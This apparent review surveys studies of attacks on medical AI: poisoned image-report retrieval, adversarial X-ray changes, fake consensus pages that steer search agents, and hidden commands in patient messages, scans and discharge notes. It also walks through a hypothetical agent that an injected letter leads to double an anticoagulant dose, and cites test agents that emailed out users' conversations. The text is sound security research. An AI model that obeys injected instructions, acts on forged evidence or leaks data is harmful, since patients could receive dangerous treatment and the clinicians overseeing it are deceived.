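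Each image comes with a subtly false report. It may describe a finding as more or less severe, replace the diagnosis with one that looks similar and is about as common, or change the recommended follow-up. Yang and colleagues avoided obvious errors because models often correct them.

The 40 planted pairs made up less than 1% of each collection. With CLIP as the retriever on IU-Xray, a planted pair came first for 33% of questions and was among the top five for 76%. Raising the planted share to 8% brought retrieval success close to 100%.

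The attack lowered the performance of GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and LLaVA-Med by an average of 8.78% across five datasets, two of chest X-rays and three of tissue slides. This average includes questions for which the retriever returned a genuine item, so it understates the effect of retrieving a planted one. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-5 scored 92 for classifying bowel tissue with clean retrieval, 77 under attack with CLIP, and 0 on the questions for which the retriever had returned a planted item.

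Yang and colleagues also found that the attack needed both altered images and false reports. When they left the images unaltered, performance recovered because the retriever returned fewer of the planted pairs. Performance also recovered when they kept the altered images but attached the true reports.

Seven filters did little to stop the planted pairs from reaching the top five. The best one, which removes pairs whose image and text embeddings disagree, lowered the rate from 76% to 58%. None of the others brought it below 70%. These filters look for outliers or odd wording, whereas M³Att places its images in the middle of a cluster and keeps the style of a normal report.

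Two medical doctoral students also tried to find the false reports among 200 texts. Their average F1 was 0.49 when 20 of the texts were false and 0.09 when two were. The same few false alarms reduce F1 much more when there are only two reports to find, so the drop does not mean that the reports had become harder to recognise. The students' poor results suggest that a quick read-through would miss many planted reports, but two readers are too few to say how an experienced radiologist would do.

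### Altering the patient's image instead

An attacker can also change the image used to search the collection, without altering the collection itself. In *Medusa* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the attacker alters a healthy patient's X-ray so that the retriever returns reports about sick patients. The attacker can submit images to the system but does not know its parameters or which retriever it uses, and works out the changes on substitute models.

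Let *v* be the embedding of the altered image, *t*₀ that of the true report, and *t*₁ to *t*ₖ those of reports describing the disease the attacker wants. The attacker minimises this loss:

*L* = −log( *A* / (*A* + *B*) )

*A* = Σ exp(cos(*v*, *t*ᵢ)/*τ*), summed over the false reports

*B* = exp(cos(*v*, *t*₀)/*τ*)

The loss falls as the image moves towards the false reports and away from the true one. Shang and colleagues set *τ* to 0.07, which magnifies small differences. If there is a single false report whose cosine starts at 0.30, and the true report's starts at 0.35, the fraction *A*/(*A* + *B*) is 33%. Swapping the two cosines changes each by only 0.05 but raises the fraction to 67%.

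The attack sums this loss over several medical encoders and a general one, and penalises changes that affect the encoders differently. It then refines the image on models left out of the first stage. Both steps are meant to help the attack work against an unknown retriever.

The researchers altered 100 normal chest X-rays to try to produce false diagnoses of pneumonia and oedema (a build-up of fluid). They used three medical retrievers and two vision-language models, LLaVA and LLaVA-Med. They counted an attack as successful if another language model classified the resulting report as describing the disease. On 500 reports, its classifications matched those of medical annotators 96.6% of the time.

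Medusa's success rate depended heavily on the retriever. In the pneumonia task with LLaVA-Med, when pixels could change by up to 2 grey levels out of 255, the attack succeeded for 98% of images with PMC-CLIP, 48% with BiomedCLIP and 14% with MONET. Two older attacks also reached about 95% against PMC-CLIP, so the high rate there reflects the retriever more than Medusa. When the limit was 8 grey levels, Medusa succeeded for 98% of images with PMC-CLIP, 66% with BiomedCLIP and 63% with MONET.

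The reported average success rate above 90% applies to only one of the four combinations of task and model, and only when the image was changed by 32 grey levels. The other three averaged 82% to 83% at that setting. A change of 32 grey levels is about 13 times what Bortsova and colleagues considered subtle, so someone looking at the X-ray might well notice it.

Shang and colleagues tested four ways of cleaning the image before the search, including random resizing and a program that adds noise and then removes it. The attack still succeeded 39% to 57% of the time. Every document retrieved was genuine, so filtering or signing the collection would not help, but a digital signature on the patient's X-ray could reveal that the image had been changed.

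The test collection also made the attack easier. For each task it held 1,000 reports of the target disease and 1,000 normal ones, so the attacker only had to shift the image's match from one half to the other. Reaching one particular diagnosis would probably be harder in a collection covering hundreds of conditions.

### When the wrong documents help

*Adversarial Databases Improve Success in Retrieval-based Large Language Models* (Wu, Koo and colleagues, 2024) found that irrelevant documents can improve a model's answers. The researchers gave five open models 858 multiple-choice questions on kidney medicine, each with the three best-matching chunks of text from one of four collections. Two collections were relevant: the study guide that accompanies the questions, and UpToDate, a clinical reference. The other two were the Bible and a file of random words. The table shows the share of correct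 answers.

| Model | No documents | Study guide | UpToDate | Bible | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7b | 40.2% | 59.2% | 54.3% | 54.6% | 55.3% |
| Gemma 7b | 36.8% | 41.1% | 37.2% | 38.1% | 38.1% |
| Zephyr 7b | 29.3% | 33.4% | 32.9% | 32.3% | 21.2% |
| Llama 3 8b | 53.7% | 57.0% | 55.4% | 51.7% | 40.4% |
| Phi-3 | 51.4% | 51.0% | 48.4% | 48.2% | 42.4% |

Mixtral did as well with the Bible as with UpToDate. Wu and colleagues suggest that the extra text shifts the model's attention to different parts of the question, and illustrate this with a smaller model. Formatting may also explain the result, because a program extracted the answers by looking for fixed word patterns. Any change that led Mixtral to state its choice more clearly could therefore have raised its score.

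The effect did not hold for every model. Random words lowered Llama 3's score by 13 points, Phi-3's by 9 and Zephyr's by 8. Phi-3 even did worse with UpToDate than with no documents.

These results don't contradict the attack findings, because the "adversarial" text here is irrelevant rather than false. Unlike a planted document, which supports a particular wrong answer, a Bible passage supports none of the choices. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a real attack because it studies mixtures of harmful and helpful health evidence. Yang and colleagues cite it as showing that adversarial evidence significantly misleads models that reason from clinical text.

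### Competing passages and the model's own knowledge

Yang and colleagues passed only the top result to the model in their main tests, so when that result was a planted pair, the model had no genuine report to compare it with. Passing on five results raises the chance that the model receives at least one planted item from 33% to 76% on IU-Xray, but genuine reports may then outnumber the planted ones, and voting defences rely on that majority. The single-result tests therefore don't show whether a system that uses five results would be safer or less safe.

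The model's own knowledge also affects its answers. The next table gives scores for yes/no questions about IU-Xray images, where 0 again means guessing and 100 means a perfect score. The last column covers only the questions for which the retriever returned a planted pair.

| Model | No retrieval | Clean retrieval | Planted pair retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.3 | 93.9 | 87.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.2 | 72.6 | 66.5 |
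| GPT-4o | 67.4 | 89.6 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA-Med | 14.6 | 72.5 | 28.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 53.2 | 20.5 |

GPT-5 and Gemini gained little from retrieval and lost only about 6 points when the report was false. LLaVA-Med and Claude depended on retrieval for most of their score and lost 45 and 33 points, respectively. The comparison is rough because the last column covers different questions from the others.

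However, a planted report can apparently mislead a model even on questions it could have answered correctly without one. Without retrieval, LLaVA-Med scored 66 on MIMIC-CXR, the highest of the five models, and clean retrieval did not improve its score. With a planted report, its score fell to 23.

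## What happens when false claims come from the web or the patient record?

An attacker who cannot add documents to a hospital's collection can still publish a web page, and patients, clinicians and clerks add text to medical records. A false statement in either place can mislead a model, even without a hidden command.

### Lies without instructions

In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) uses the term "attack by content" for manipulating an AI agent with false, biased or incomplete information. For example, a dishonest seller of airline tickets could write on a web page that a shopping agent must ignore cheaper competitors. This is a prompt injection, and a filter could catch it because it is a command. The seller could instead falsely promise to refund 90% of the price after three days. The agent would then buy the same ticket for a reason that would be good if it were true. The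 medical equivalent is a page that describes an invented trial of a supplement but contains no instruction to recommend it.

Developers can train a model to recognise commands in a retrieved document, but the invented trial contains none. A stricter filter would not help, because the agent has to read claims and act on them. False claims are also hard to detect from their wording. Schlichtkrull cites evidence that people do no better than chance at detecting deception from a statement alone, and that language models can write false claims in the style of true ones.

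The proposed remedy is automated fact-checking. The agent would pick out the claims worth checking, search for evidence, examine the source, decide whether to accept each claim and explain the decision to the user.

Schlichtkrull gave 19 models 60 invented scenarios, ten of them about health. In each, a model doing research for a user received one false document and decided whether to include it in a summary. On average, the models included 73% of the false health documents. The paper gives this average as 75%, which does not match its results for the 19 models it lists. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected all ten documents, while Command A and two versions of Gemma 3 included all ten.

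Schlichtkrull then repeated the test with a sentence refuting the document, a critical description of its source, or both. The results cover all six subjects, including finance, law and charity scams, with no separate figures for health.

| What the model received | Average share of false documents included | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| The document alone | 88% | 62–98% |
| Document and fact-check | 39% | 3–77% |
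| Document and source warning | 15% | 0–50% |
| All three | 5% | 0–32% |

These results assume perfect fact-checking, because Schlichtkrull supplied the refutations instead of having the models find them. According to the paper, the best automated systems correctly verify only 60 to 65% of real-world claims. If a failed check left the model as likely to include the document as before, the 39% would rise to between 56% and 59%. An attacker could also plant false pages where the fact-checker looks for evidence. Every document in the test was false, so a model that rejected everything would have had a perfect score.

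### Search agents and an invented supplement

A search agent normally has several results to compare. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether false pages among real ones could make an agent recommend an attacker's product. They used 13 models and 44 questions, 11 of them about health, such as which supplements help with type 2 diabetes. For that question, the attacker wanted the agent to recommend "GlucoBalance Pro", a product the researchers had made up.

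A program intercepted the agent's searches and replaced the top one or three of up to ten real Google results with false ones, without publishing any false pages on the web. The experiment therefore assumes that the attacker already ranks high in search results, which could be the hardest part in practice.

The table shows how often the agent recommended the attacker's product, including recommendations that came with a caveat such as "consult your doctor". Each health figure is based on 143 attempts.

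| Attack | What the agent receives | Success, health | Success, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden command | Invisible page text telling the agent to recommend the product | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Hidden claim | Invisible page text containing false evidence | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| Misleading preview | A search preview that praises the product, linked to a neutral page | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Forged authority | One page that claims expert or institutional backing | 7.0% | 14.2% |
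| False consensus | Three kinds of source that agree without citing each other | 8.4% | 24.8% |
| Citation chain | An authority, a review that cites it and a forum post that cites both | 23.1% | 37.2% |

On health questions, hidden text worked in 3 of 286 attempts (1%) and persuasive visible pages in 55 of 429 (13%). Visible pages did better on questions about law and consumer technology, where the citation chain succeeded in 42% and 66% of attempts respectively.

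The results also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano never recommended the attacker's health product, while Gemini 3 Flash recommended it in 13 of 66 attempts (20%). These rates are far below Schlichtkrull's 73%, but he tested older models and showed them only the false document. Those models also had to decide only whether to pass it on, which is a smaller step than recommending a product.

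Against Gemini 3 Flash, false consensus succeeded in 39% of attempts with one planted source, 55% with two and 77% with three, across all subjects. Extra copies of the same forged authority page made almost no difference, and neither did the position of the planted pages in the results. The attack apparently works by making one attacker look like several independent sources. If each source wrongly praised a useless product 20% of the time, three independent sources would all do so only 0.8% of the time, so their agreement would be strong evidence. But if one person wrote all three pages, their agreement would be no stronger evidence than a single page.

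Some attacks shifted the model's answer towards the attacker's aim without producing a recommendation. Chen and colleagues also scored each answer from 0 (in line with the correct reference answer) to 1 (fully in line with the attacker's aim). In 56 of the 799 health attempts that counted as failures, the score was at least 0.3 higher than the same model's score without an attack. This is a noticeable shift, since a neutral mention of the product scores 0.25. Five of the 56 were attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6, against which no attack was recorded as successful.

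Chen and colleagues then told three of the more vulnerable models to treat web content as potentially hostile, rank sources by reliability and look for two or three independent ones. Across all subjects, these instructions lowered the attacks' success rate from 31% to 25% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20% to 13% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 17% to 6% for MiniMax M2.7. They did not reduce the success rate of the citation chain against Gemini, which was 66% without the instructions and 68% with them. This may be because the chain provides the corroboration that the model was told to look for.

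The perfect health scores may also depend on the subject. GPT-5.4-mini averaged only 1.4 searches per question, and Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT models rely more on what they learned in training. That would work well for diabetes, which has a large literature. When asked about add-ons for OpenClaw, a recent AI agent program, the same model recommended an invented add-on in all ten attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected all ten fakes, but in eight of ten tests without an attack it also dismissed OpenClaw itself or its genuine add-ons. A new drug or a newly described disease might cause similar problems, but the study did not test one. It also did not test false doses or drug interactions, because every attack promoted a product or service.

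### A disease with no patients

In at least one documented case, a public chatbot repeated a planted medical claim even though researchers did not control its search results. In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and blamed it on computer screens. The team uploaded two fake studies to a preprint server, where researchers post papers before peer review. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that both have since been taken down.

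A careful reader could easily have spotted the hoax. *The fake disease that fooled the internet*, from Gavi, the vaccine alliance, reports that the hoax's named authors and their affiliations were invented, and that the listed funders included the "University of Fellowship of the Ring". ChatGPT could still suggest bixonimania when someone described sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*.

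This was a deliberate deception, carried out for research. It shows that fabricated papers can reach the public through a chatbot, but it gives no success rate to compare with those for search agents. False claims about an invented disease are also unusually easy to plant, because no genuine papers exist to contradict them. Taking the papers down stops a chatbot from finding them in a search, but a model that learned the claims in training could keep repeating them.

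### Invented details in a patient's case

A false statement in a patient's notes doesn't need a high search ranking to reach the model, because the software supplies the notes to the model as the facts of the case. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (2025), Omar, Sorin and colleagues wrote 300 short patient cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical or imaging sign, or medical condition. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives as examples a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". After physicians checked the cases, the researchers gave them to six models.

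An answer counted as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the invented detail as though it were real. The hallucination rate was between 50% and 82%, depending on the model and settings. A warning prompt lowered the average from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best model, from 53% to 23%. Reducing the randomness of the models' answers by setting their temperature to zero made no significant difference.

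Omar and colleagues' warning was general, so the model still had to work out which detail was false. Schlichtkrull's source warnings had a larger effect, but they identified the suspect document. Every case in Omar and colleagues' study contained a fabrication, so the results don't show how often the warning would lead a model to treat a rare but genuine test as suspect.

Omar and colleagues' experiment measured susceptibility to error, although they call these cases "adversarial hallucination attacks". The invented details weren't chosen to produce a particular diagnosis or treatment, and a clinician who mistyped the name of a test could get the same response. A hallucination in this test might be a harmless explanation of a nonexistent sign or a recommendation to treat it. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, similarly point out that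 in orthodontic advice, a fabricated citation and a fabricated treatment protocol count equally in a hallucination rate but would lead a clinician to do very different things.

Most of these models are now old, but newer ones may not be safer. Respan, a software vendor, reports that GPT-5 hallucinated in 65% of cases in a 2026 follow-up, compared with 53% for GPT-4o.

### False advice in a discharge note

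In February 2026, *The Lancet Digital Health* published a larger study led by Omar. The researchers took real discharge notes, which summarise a patient's hospital stay and further care, and inserted one false recommendation into each. They also used health myths from Reddit and 300 simulated cases. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* reports 3.4 million prompts across 20 models, but *Can Medical AI Lie?*, from the researchers' own institution, Mount Sinai, reports more than a million prompts across nine models.

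The discharge notes misled models more often than the social media posts did, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). The news aggregator Particle.news gives failure rates of about 46% for clinical language and 9% for casual language in *Lancet Study Finds Popular Chatbots Endorse Harmful Medical Myths When Phrased Clinically*. One false recommendation was to drink cold milk every day for bleeding in the oesophagus.

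HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* quotes Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, as saying that what matters to these models is "less whether a claim is correct than how it is written". The gap between discharge notes and Reddit posts is weak evidence for this, because the two sources contained different claims. Models may have learned in training that the popular health myths in the Reddit posts are false, whereas the researchers had just made up the recommendations in the notes. Writing the same claim in both styles would separate the two explanations.

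Another part of the study is a better test of wording, because the researchers presented claims both neutrally and with ten kinds of logical fallacy. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that the models were generally better at recognising the problem when the text contained an explicit fallacy, so an attacker might do better to state a falsehood plainly than to argue for it. Larger models also tended to be less susceptible, with some exceptions.

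This study, too, measured susceptibility to error. The false recommendations were deliberate, but the researchers did not tailor them to each model or target a particular patient. A doctor could create the same problem by copying advice into the wrong note. A real attacker could test many false statements on a similar model and insert the one that misled it most often. The published rates could therefore understate the risk from someone who can edit the record.

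Checking claims against the medical literature would catch only some of these falsehoods. A search could show that cold milk does not treat a bleeding oesophagus, and should find no test called "serum neurostatin". But it would not expose a false penicillin allergy or potassium result, which is medically plausible and wrong only for that patient. To catch that, the software would have to compare the note with the original laboratory result or pharmacy record, or someone would have to ask the patient.

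## How do hidden instructions take over a clinical model or agent?

Anyone who can add a false allergy to a patient's notes can also add a command for the model. The false allergy matters only when a question involves that drug, whereas a command can tell the model to name a particular treatment whatever the question, or to use a tool that nobody asked it to use.

### One stream of text

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The sequence usually starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. The user's question comes next, followed by any records or web pages the software has fetched. The model calculates the probability of each possible next token from all the preceding tokens. Labels may mark where a document starts and ends, but they are also tokens, and an attacker can write similar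 ones.

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. A hospital database can receive a search command and a patient's name separately, so it never runs the name as a command, whatever the name contains. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, trace prompt injection to the lack of any such enforced boundary in a model's input. In simplified form, they define a successful injection like this:

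*M*(*I*, *D* ⊕ *A*) ≈ *M*(*I* ⊕ *A*, *D*)

Here *M* is the model's output, *I* the instructions, *D* the data, *A* the attacker's text, and ⊕ joins two pieces of text. The attacker has hidden *A* in the data, but the output is about the same as if *A* had been part of the instructions.

Developers train models to give priority to the system prompt and the user, and to disregard commands in documents. This is a learned tendency, not a rule enforced by the software, so a model can ignore a command worded one way and obey the same command worded another way. Medical records probably make the tendency harder to learn, because they are full of genuine instructions. A discharge letter may tell the family doctor to stop one drug and repeat a blood test on Monday, and an agent asked to carry out the discharge plan has to act on both. An attacker's command to the model can have the same grammar as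 a doctor's instruction to a colleague, so the model cannot tell them apart by grammar alone.

In a direct injection, the command is in the user's message. In an indirect injection, it is in material that the software fetches, such as a web page or a patient record. Malware can rewrite a message after the user sends it, so the attacker in a direct injection is not always the user. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) notes that traditional data tampering can become prompt injection when software later copies the altered record into the model's input.

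### Thalidomide for morning sickness

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) staged conversations in which an attacker had tampered with the patient's messages. In each of 12 scenarios, the attacker wanted the model to recommend an unsuitable treatment, such as red ginseng for high blood pressure, the opioid oxycodone for a tension headache, or thalidomide, which causes birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

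Each conversation had six turns. Software added the hidden instruction at the third turn, and the researchers checked the treatment recommended at the fourth. They ran every scenario three times on each of three small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), with and without the injection, making 216 dialogues in total. The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 injected dialogues (94%) and 4 of 108 controls (4%). GPT-4o-mini and Gemini gave it in every injected dialogue. Claude gave it in 30 of 36 and refused all three times to recommend thalidomide.

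The paper breaks the results down by degree of harm, but its counts for the two upper levels do not match its own list of scenarios, so the totals are more reliable. These totals combine recommendations of very different severity. In 45 of the 102 successful attacks, the attacker was promoting red ginseng, though the clinicians on the team rated even this as highly harmful for a patient with active bleeding or in cancer treatment. In the dialogues where the attacker promoted something else, 57 of 63 attacks (90%) succeeded.

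The patient asked about safety at the fifth turn, but the unsafe recommendation was still present at the sixth in 75 of the 108 injected dialogues (69%). It persisted in 30 or 31 of 36 dialogues each for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, and in 14 of 36 for Claude. Some of this would have happened without an attack, since in the opioid scenarios the recommendation remained at the end of 10 of 36 control dialogues, compared with 18 of 36 injected ones.

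In October 2025 the team tried the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models, with one hidden instruction in the first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did in four of five. None did so in five control runs. In the run where the attack failed, Claude first referred to the injected material and then corrected itself. The test covered only one scenario, and with five successes in five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends down to 48%. Still, the test shows that a flagship model can recommend one of the drugs best known to be dangerous in pregnancy after a single tampered message.

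For the most dangerous drugs, the hidden text contained invented meta-analyses and guidelines, because subtler instructions had often failed. The study therefore doesn't separate the effect of a command from that of false evidence, which can mislead a model by itself.

The attack also assumed that malicious code in a browser extension, a plug-in or the middleware between patient and model could change messages in transit. An attacker who fully controls the browser has less need to manipulate the model, since the same code could rewrite the answer on the patient's screen. Injection is more useful when the attacker can alter only the model's input. It also spares the attacker from writing replies, because the model adapts the bad advice to the patient and generates justifications for it if the patient questions it. The experiment had no clinician checking the answers.

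### An app's hidden prompt

Many health apps pass the user's question to a general model with a prompt the user cannot see. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an attacker adds a sentence to that prompt. They gave several models 200 hospital discharge notes and asked for recommendations on vaccination, drugs and diagnostic tests. The added sentences were instructions to argue against the COVID-19 vaccine, to recommend ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin, which is a dangerous combination, or to order a list of unnecessary scans. The table shows how often each model recommended each item before and after the change.

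| Recommendation | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine | 100% → 4% | 88% → 6% | 99.5% → 2.5% |
| Dangerous drug pair | 0.5% → 81% | 1% → 61% | 3% → 86% |
| MRI scan | 25% → 89% | 30% → 94% | 36% → 95.5% |

These rates are weak evidence of whether a model can resist an outsider, because the model was following the app's prompt, as developers want it to. The risk comes from whoever controls the app. A patient using a third-party chatbot can't see whether its maker, or someone who broke into its server, has added a line to the prompt. The team recommends making all prompts visible to users.

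PMC-Llama, an older medical model, recommended the dangerous pair in only 11% of cases after the attack. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its poor ability to follow instructions of any kind. The attacker's wording also had to fit the patient. The vaccine attack on GPT-4 worked less well on published case reports because the attacker had asked for complications that suited someone still in hospital, and these reports often describe how the patient recovered.

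Checking the answers afterwards may not reveal the manipulation. The paper reports that GPT-4's accuracy in telling clean answers from malicious ones was below 1%. Guessing between two options would give about 50%, so the figure probably means that GPT-4 recognised fewer than 1% of the malicious answers. Rewording the prompt before it reached the model lowered the attack's success by an average of 33% for GPT-4o, but by 6% for Llama 3.3.

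### Instructions written on a scan

A vision-language model can read words in a picture, so an attacker can put an instruction on a scan without calculating a perturbation. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) asked four models to describe images of 18 confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and microscope slides. They added an instruction to report the organ as healthy, placing it in the accompanying text, in the image itself, or in another image shown just before.

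Across 594 attacks, every model became much worse at reporting cancer. GPT-4o missed 22% of the lesions in unaltered images and 89% when an instruction was injected. The miss rate rose from 17% to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 35% to 70% for Claude 3 Opus, and from 41% to 92% for Reka Core. An instruction in the preceding image did less damage than one in the text or the scan.

A radiologist would notice large white letters across a liver, so faint or tiny text is the more realistic threat. Medical images often carry printed labels such as a scale or the patient's name, so a small extra line may not look out of place. GPT-4o and Reka Core followed instructions in faint or tiny text about as often as those in large, clear text. Faint text was much less effective against both Claude models.

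Clusmann and colleagues then tried two defences. They told the models to behave ethically, and they had a second copy of the model look for malicious content and correct the first. Neither defence protected Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core, even when the two were combined. The ethical prompt reduced the attack's success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 65% to 28%. The second copy is a poor independent check because it receives the same image and has the same weakness.

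All four models date from 2024, and 18 images is a small sample. The attacker needs access to the image, but no more than the invisible perturbations described earlier require. The attack also needs no substitute model, gradient or graphics card. Hospitals often receive scans from outside clinics on unprotected discs, so an attacker could tamper with a file before it reaches the hospital's network.

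### Thirteen models, two ways in

*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), a benchmark from a different team, compared direct and indirect injection on 13 open models, including general models such as Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 and medical ones such as MedGemma and Meditron. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 4 for clinical harm. A rating of 2 or more counted as a successful attack, and 3 or more as severe harm. The table gives the average across models, with the range in brackets.

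| Outcome | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| At least moderate harm | 89% (75–100%) | 66% (53–92%) |
| Severe harm | 80% (64–98.5%) | 28% (2–64%) |

A poisoned document therefore led to some harm in about two-thirds of cases, but the harm was usually a misleading citation or emphasis rather than a dangerous dose. Medical training gave no clear protection. Meditron, BioMistral and MMed-Llama had among the highest rates of severe harm, though they also build on older general models. Among the models tested with four simple defences, the lowest rate of severe harm under direct injection was still 51%.

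The gap between the two columns may also be due to the questions used. The direct attacks used medical exam questions about patients, while the indirect attacks started from questions about research findings, which may give a model fewer chances to recommend something dangerous.

The absolute figures are also uncertain. The judge returned a usable verdict in only 73% of 8,515 cases, and the researchers counted the other 27% as unsafe. When other models re-scored the indirect attacks, they agreed with the first judge about severe harm in 75% to 78.5% of cases.

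Every indirect test began with the poisoned document already in the model's input, so the rates would be lower in systems whose retriever sometimes fails to fetch it. None of the 13 models was a leading commercial one, so the ranking doesn't cover the systems that most patients use.

### One poisoned letter and an agent

A chatbot that follows a hidden command produces a bad answer that somebody still has to act on, whereas a clinical agent can act by itself. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to prepare repeat prescriptions, and an outside clinic sends a referral letter with a line of white text on a white background. The line is an instruction for any AI reading the letter to double the patient's dose of blood thinner and record that a specialist approved the change.

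A doctor asks the agent to prepare the patient's prescriptions. The agent searches the record, and the software adds the letter to the model's input along with the blood results and the drug list. The letter had no effect while it was only stored in the record, but the model now uses its text to work out the next step and may call the ordering tool with the doubled dose.

The ordering system accepts the order because the agent is allowed to draft orders. The attacker could not have logged in to that system, but the agent has the doctor's permission to use it. The order appears on the doctor's screen in the correct format, with a note about the specialist's approval. A careful doctor may look for the specialist's letter and stop the order. But if the hospital lets the agent renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval, the order goes directly to the pharmacy.

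The agent then saves a short summary for the next visit, stating that a specialist approved the higher dose. At that visit, it loads the summary as its own earlier work. Deleting the letter no longer helps, because the false statement is now also in the summary, where it no longer looks like outside text.

An agent also gives the attacker repeated chances. If the command worked only 5% of the time and the agent read the letter 20 times, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, assuming independent attempts. After one success, the error could persist in the agent's memory.

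This case is hypothetical, and the experiments below cover only parts of it.

### Tests on agents with tools

In *Emerging Cyber Attack Risks of Medical AI Agents*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) built agents with web-search and email tools and asked them health questions like those patients and clinicians ask. They collected real search results, then planted commands in copies of the pages inside a closed test environment. The commands told the agent to promote a product, email the user's past conversations to the attacker, or include a malicious link in its answer. The table shows how often each attack worked.

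| Model | Product moved up the list | Conversations emailed | Malicious link included |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34% | 100% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 100% | 41% |
| o1-mini | 36% | not reported | 59% |
| o1 | 21% | not reported | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 39% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 34% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2 | 7% | 10% | 24% |

The email result best shows what tools add to an attack. Both DeepSeek models emailed the conversation out in all 471 attacks, which they could not have done without an email tool. The experiment assumed that the user had let the agent send email without asking for confirmation each time. The malicious link did no damage until the user clicked on it.

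Qiu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, are especially vulnerable, but their results only partly support this. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3, which is not one, both sent every conversation. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, included the malicious link less often than GPT-4o. There is somewhat better evidence that less capable models are less vulnerable, since the researchers attribute Llama 3.2's low rates to trouble following instructions and using tools, much as with PMC-Llama. A hospital can't rely on this protection, because it would want an agent that follows instructions well.

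*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review for health systems, cites the email attack as a reason to keep each logged-in user's conversation memory separate. This would stop an attacker from reaching one patient's history through another patient's session, but it wouldn't protect the patient whose own session fetched the malicious page.

Newer tests use more realistic clinical tasks. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) runs agents in simulated workplaces, one of them medical, where the risks include unauthorised changes to records, prescriptions and bills. Without any attack, an agent based on GPT-5.1 completed an average of 53% of the medical tasks, ranging from 30% to 87% across three categories. The attack tests used only tasks that GPT-5.1 had completed, so that failures that would have happened anyway were not counted as successful attacks.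 The paper reports that medical agents lacked reliable safeguards against needless cost when each action looked clinically reasonable. An attacker who profits from scans could exploit this by making an agent order one extra scan, which rarely looks suspicious.

A model trained to resist injection can still follow a hidden instruction and give a wrong diagnosis. In one example from *SecPO* (2026), Meta-SecAlign, a model with such training, followed a hidden instruction and diagnosed an inflamed rectum in a patient with haemorrhoids. The paper's own model gave the correct diagnosis. This single example does not show how common the failure is.

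*MPIB* and the studies by Lee, Clusmann, Yang and Qiu and their colleagues all used simulated tasks or stored records, so their success rates can't be assumed to apply to a prescribing or triage assistant in daily use. Such an assistant may have extra filters, fewer tools or a pharmacist who checks each order, but it may also have weaknesses that a simulation leaves out.

### Forged data instead of commands

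Crude commands seem to work less well on recent models. In the 2026 test of search agents described earlier, invisible commands in web pages succeeded in 0.3% of attempts, compared with 7% to 36% for Qiu and colleagues' product-promotion attack in 2025. The comparison is rough because the studies used different pages, questions and definitions of success. The thalidomide results for flagship models don't contradict this pattern, because the instruction was in the user's own message, which a model is supposed to follow.

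An attacker can get around this resistance by forging data that an agent normally trusts. An agent's tools return data in a fixed format, with labels and punctuation that separate, say, an email's sender from its text. The email service fills in the sender, but whoever wrote the email controls the text. Choi and colleagues put a second, fake email inside the text of a real one, complete with the name of a trusted sender. The email program handles it as one message, but the model may process it as two. With *T* for trusted data and *U* for untrusted data, the attack succeeds if

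*M*(*I*, *T*, *U* ⊕ *A*) ≈ *M*(*I*, *T* ⊕ *A*, *U*)

The agent still does what the user asked, but it relies on false information about who wrote what. Training a model to ignore commands does not help, just as it does not help against false claims on a web page. An attack of this kind on a database works only if the punctuation is exact, but the language models often accepted punctuation that was slightly wrong, or that the software had marked as ordinary text to make it safe.

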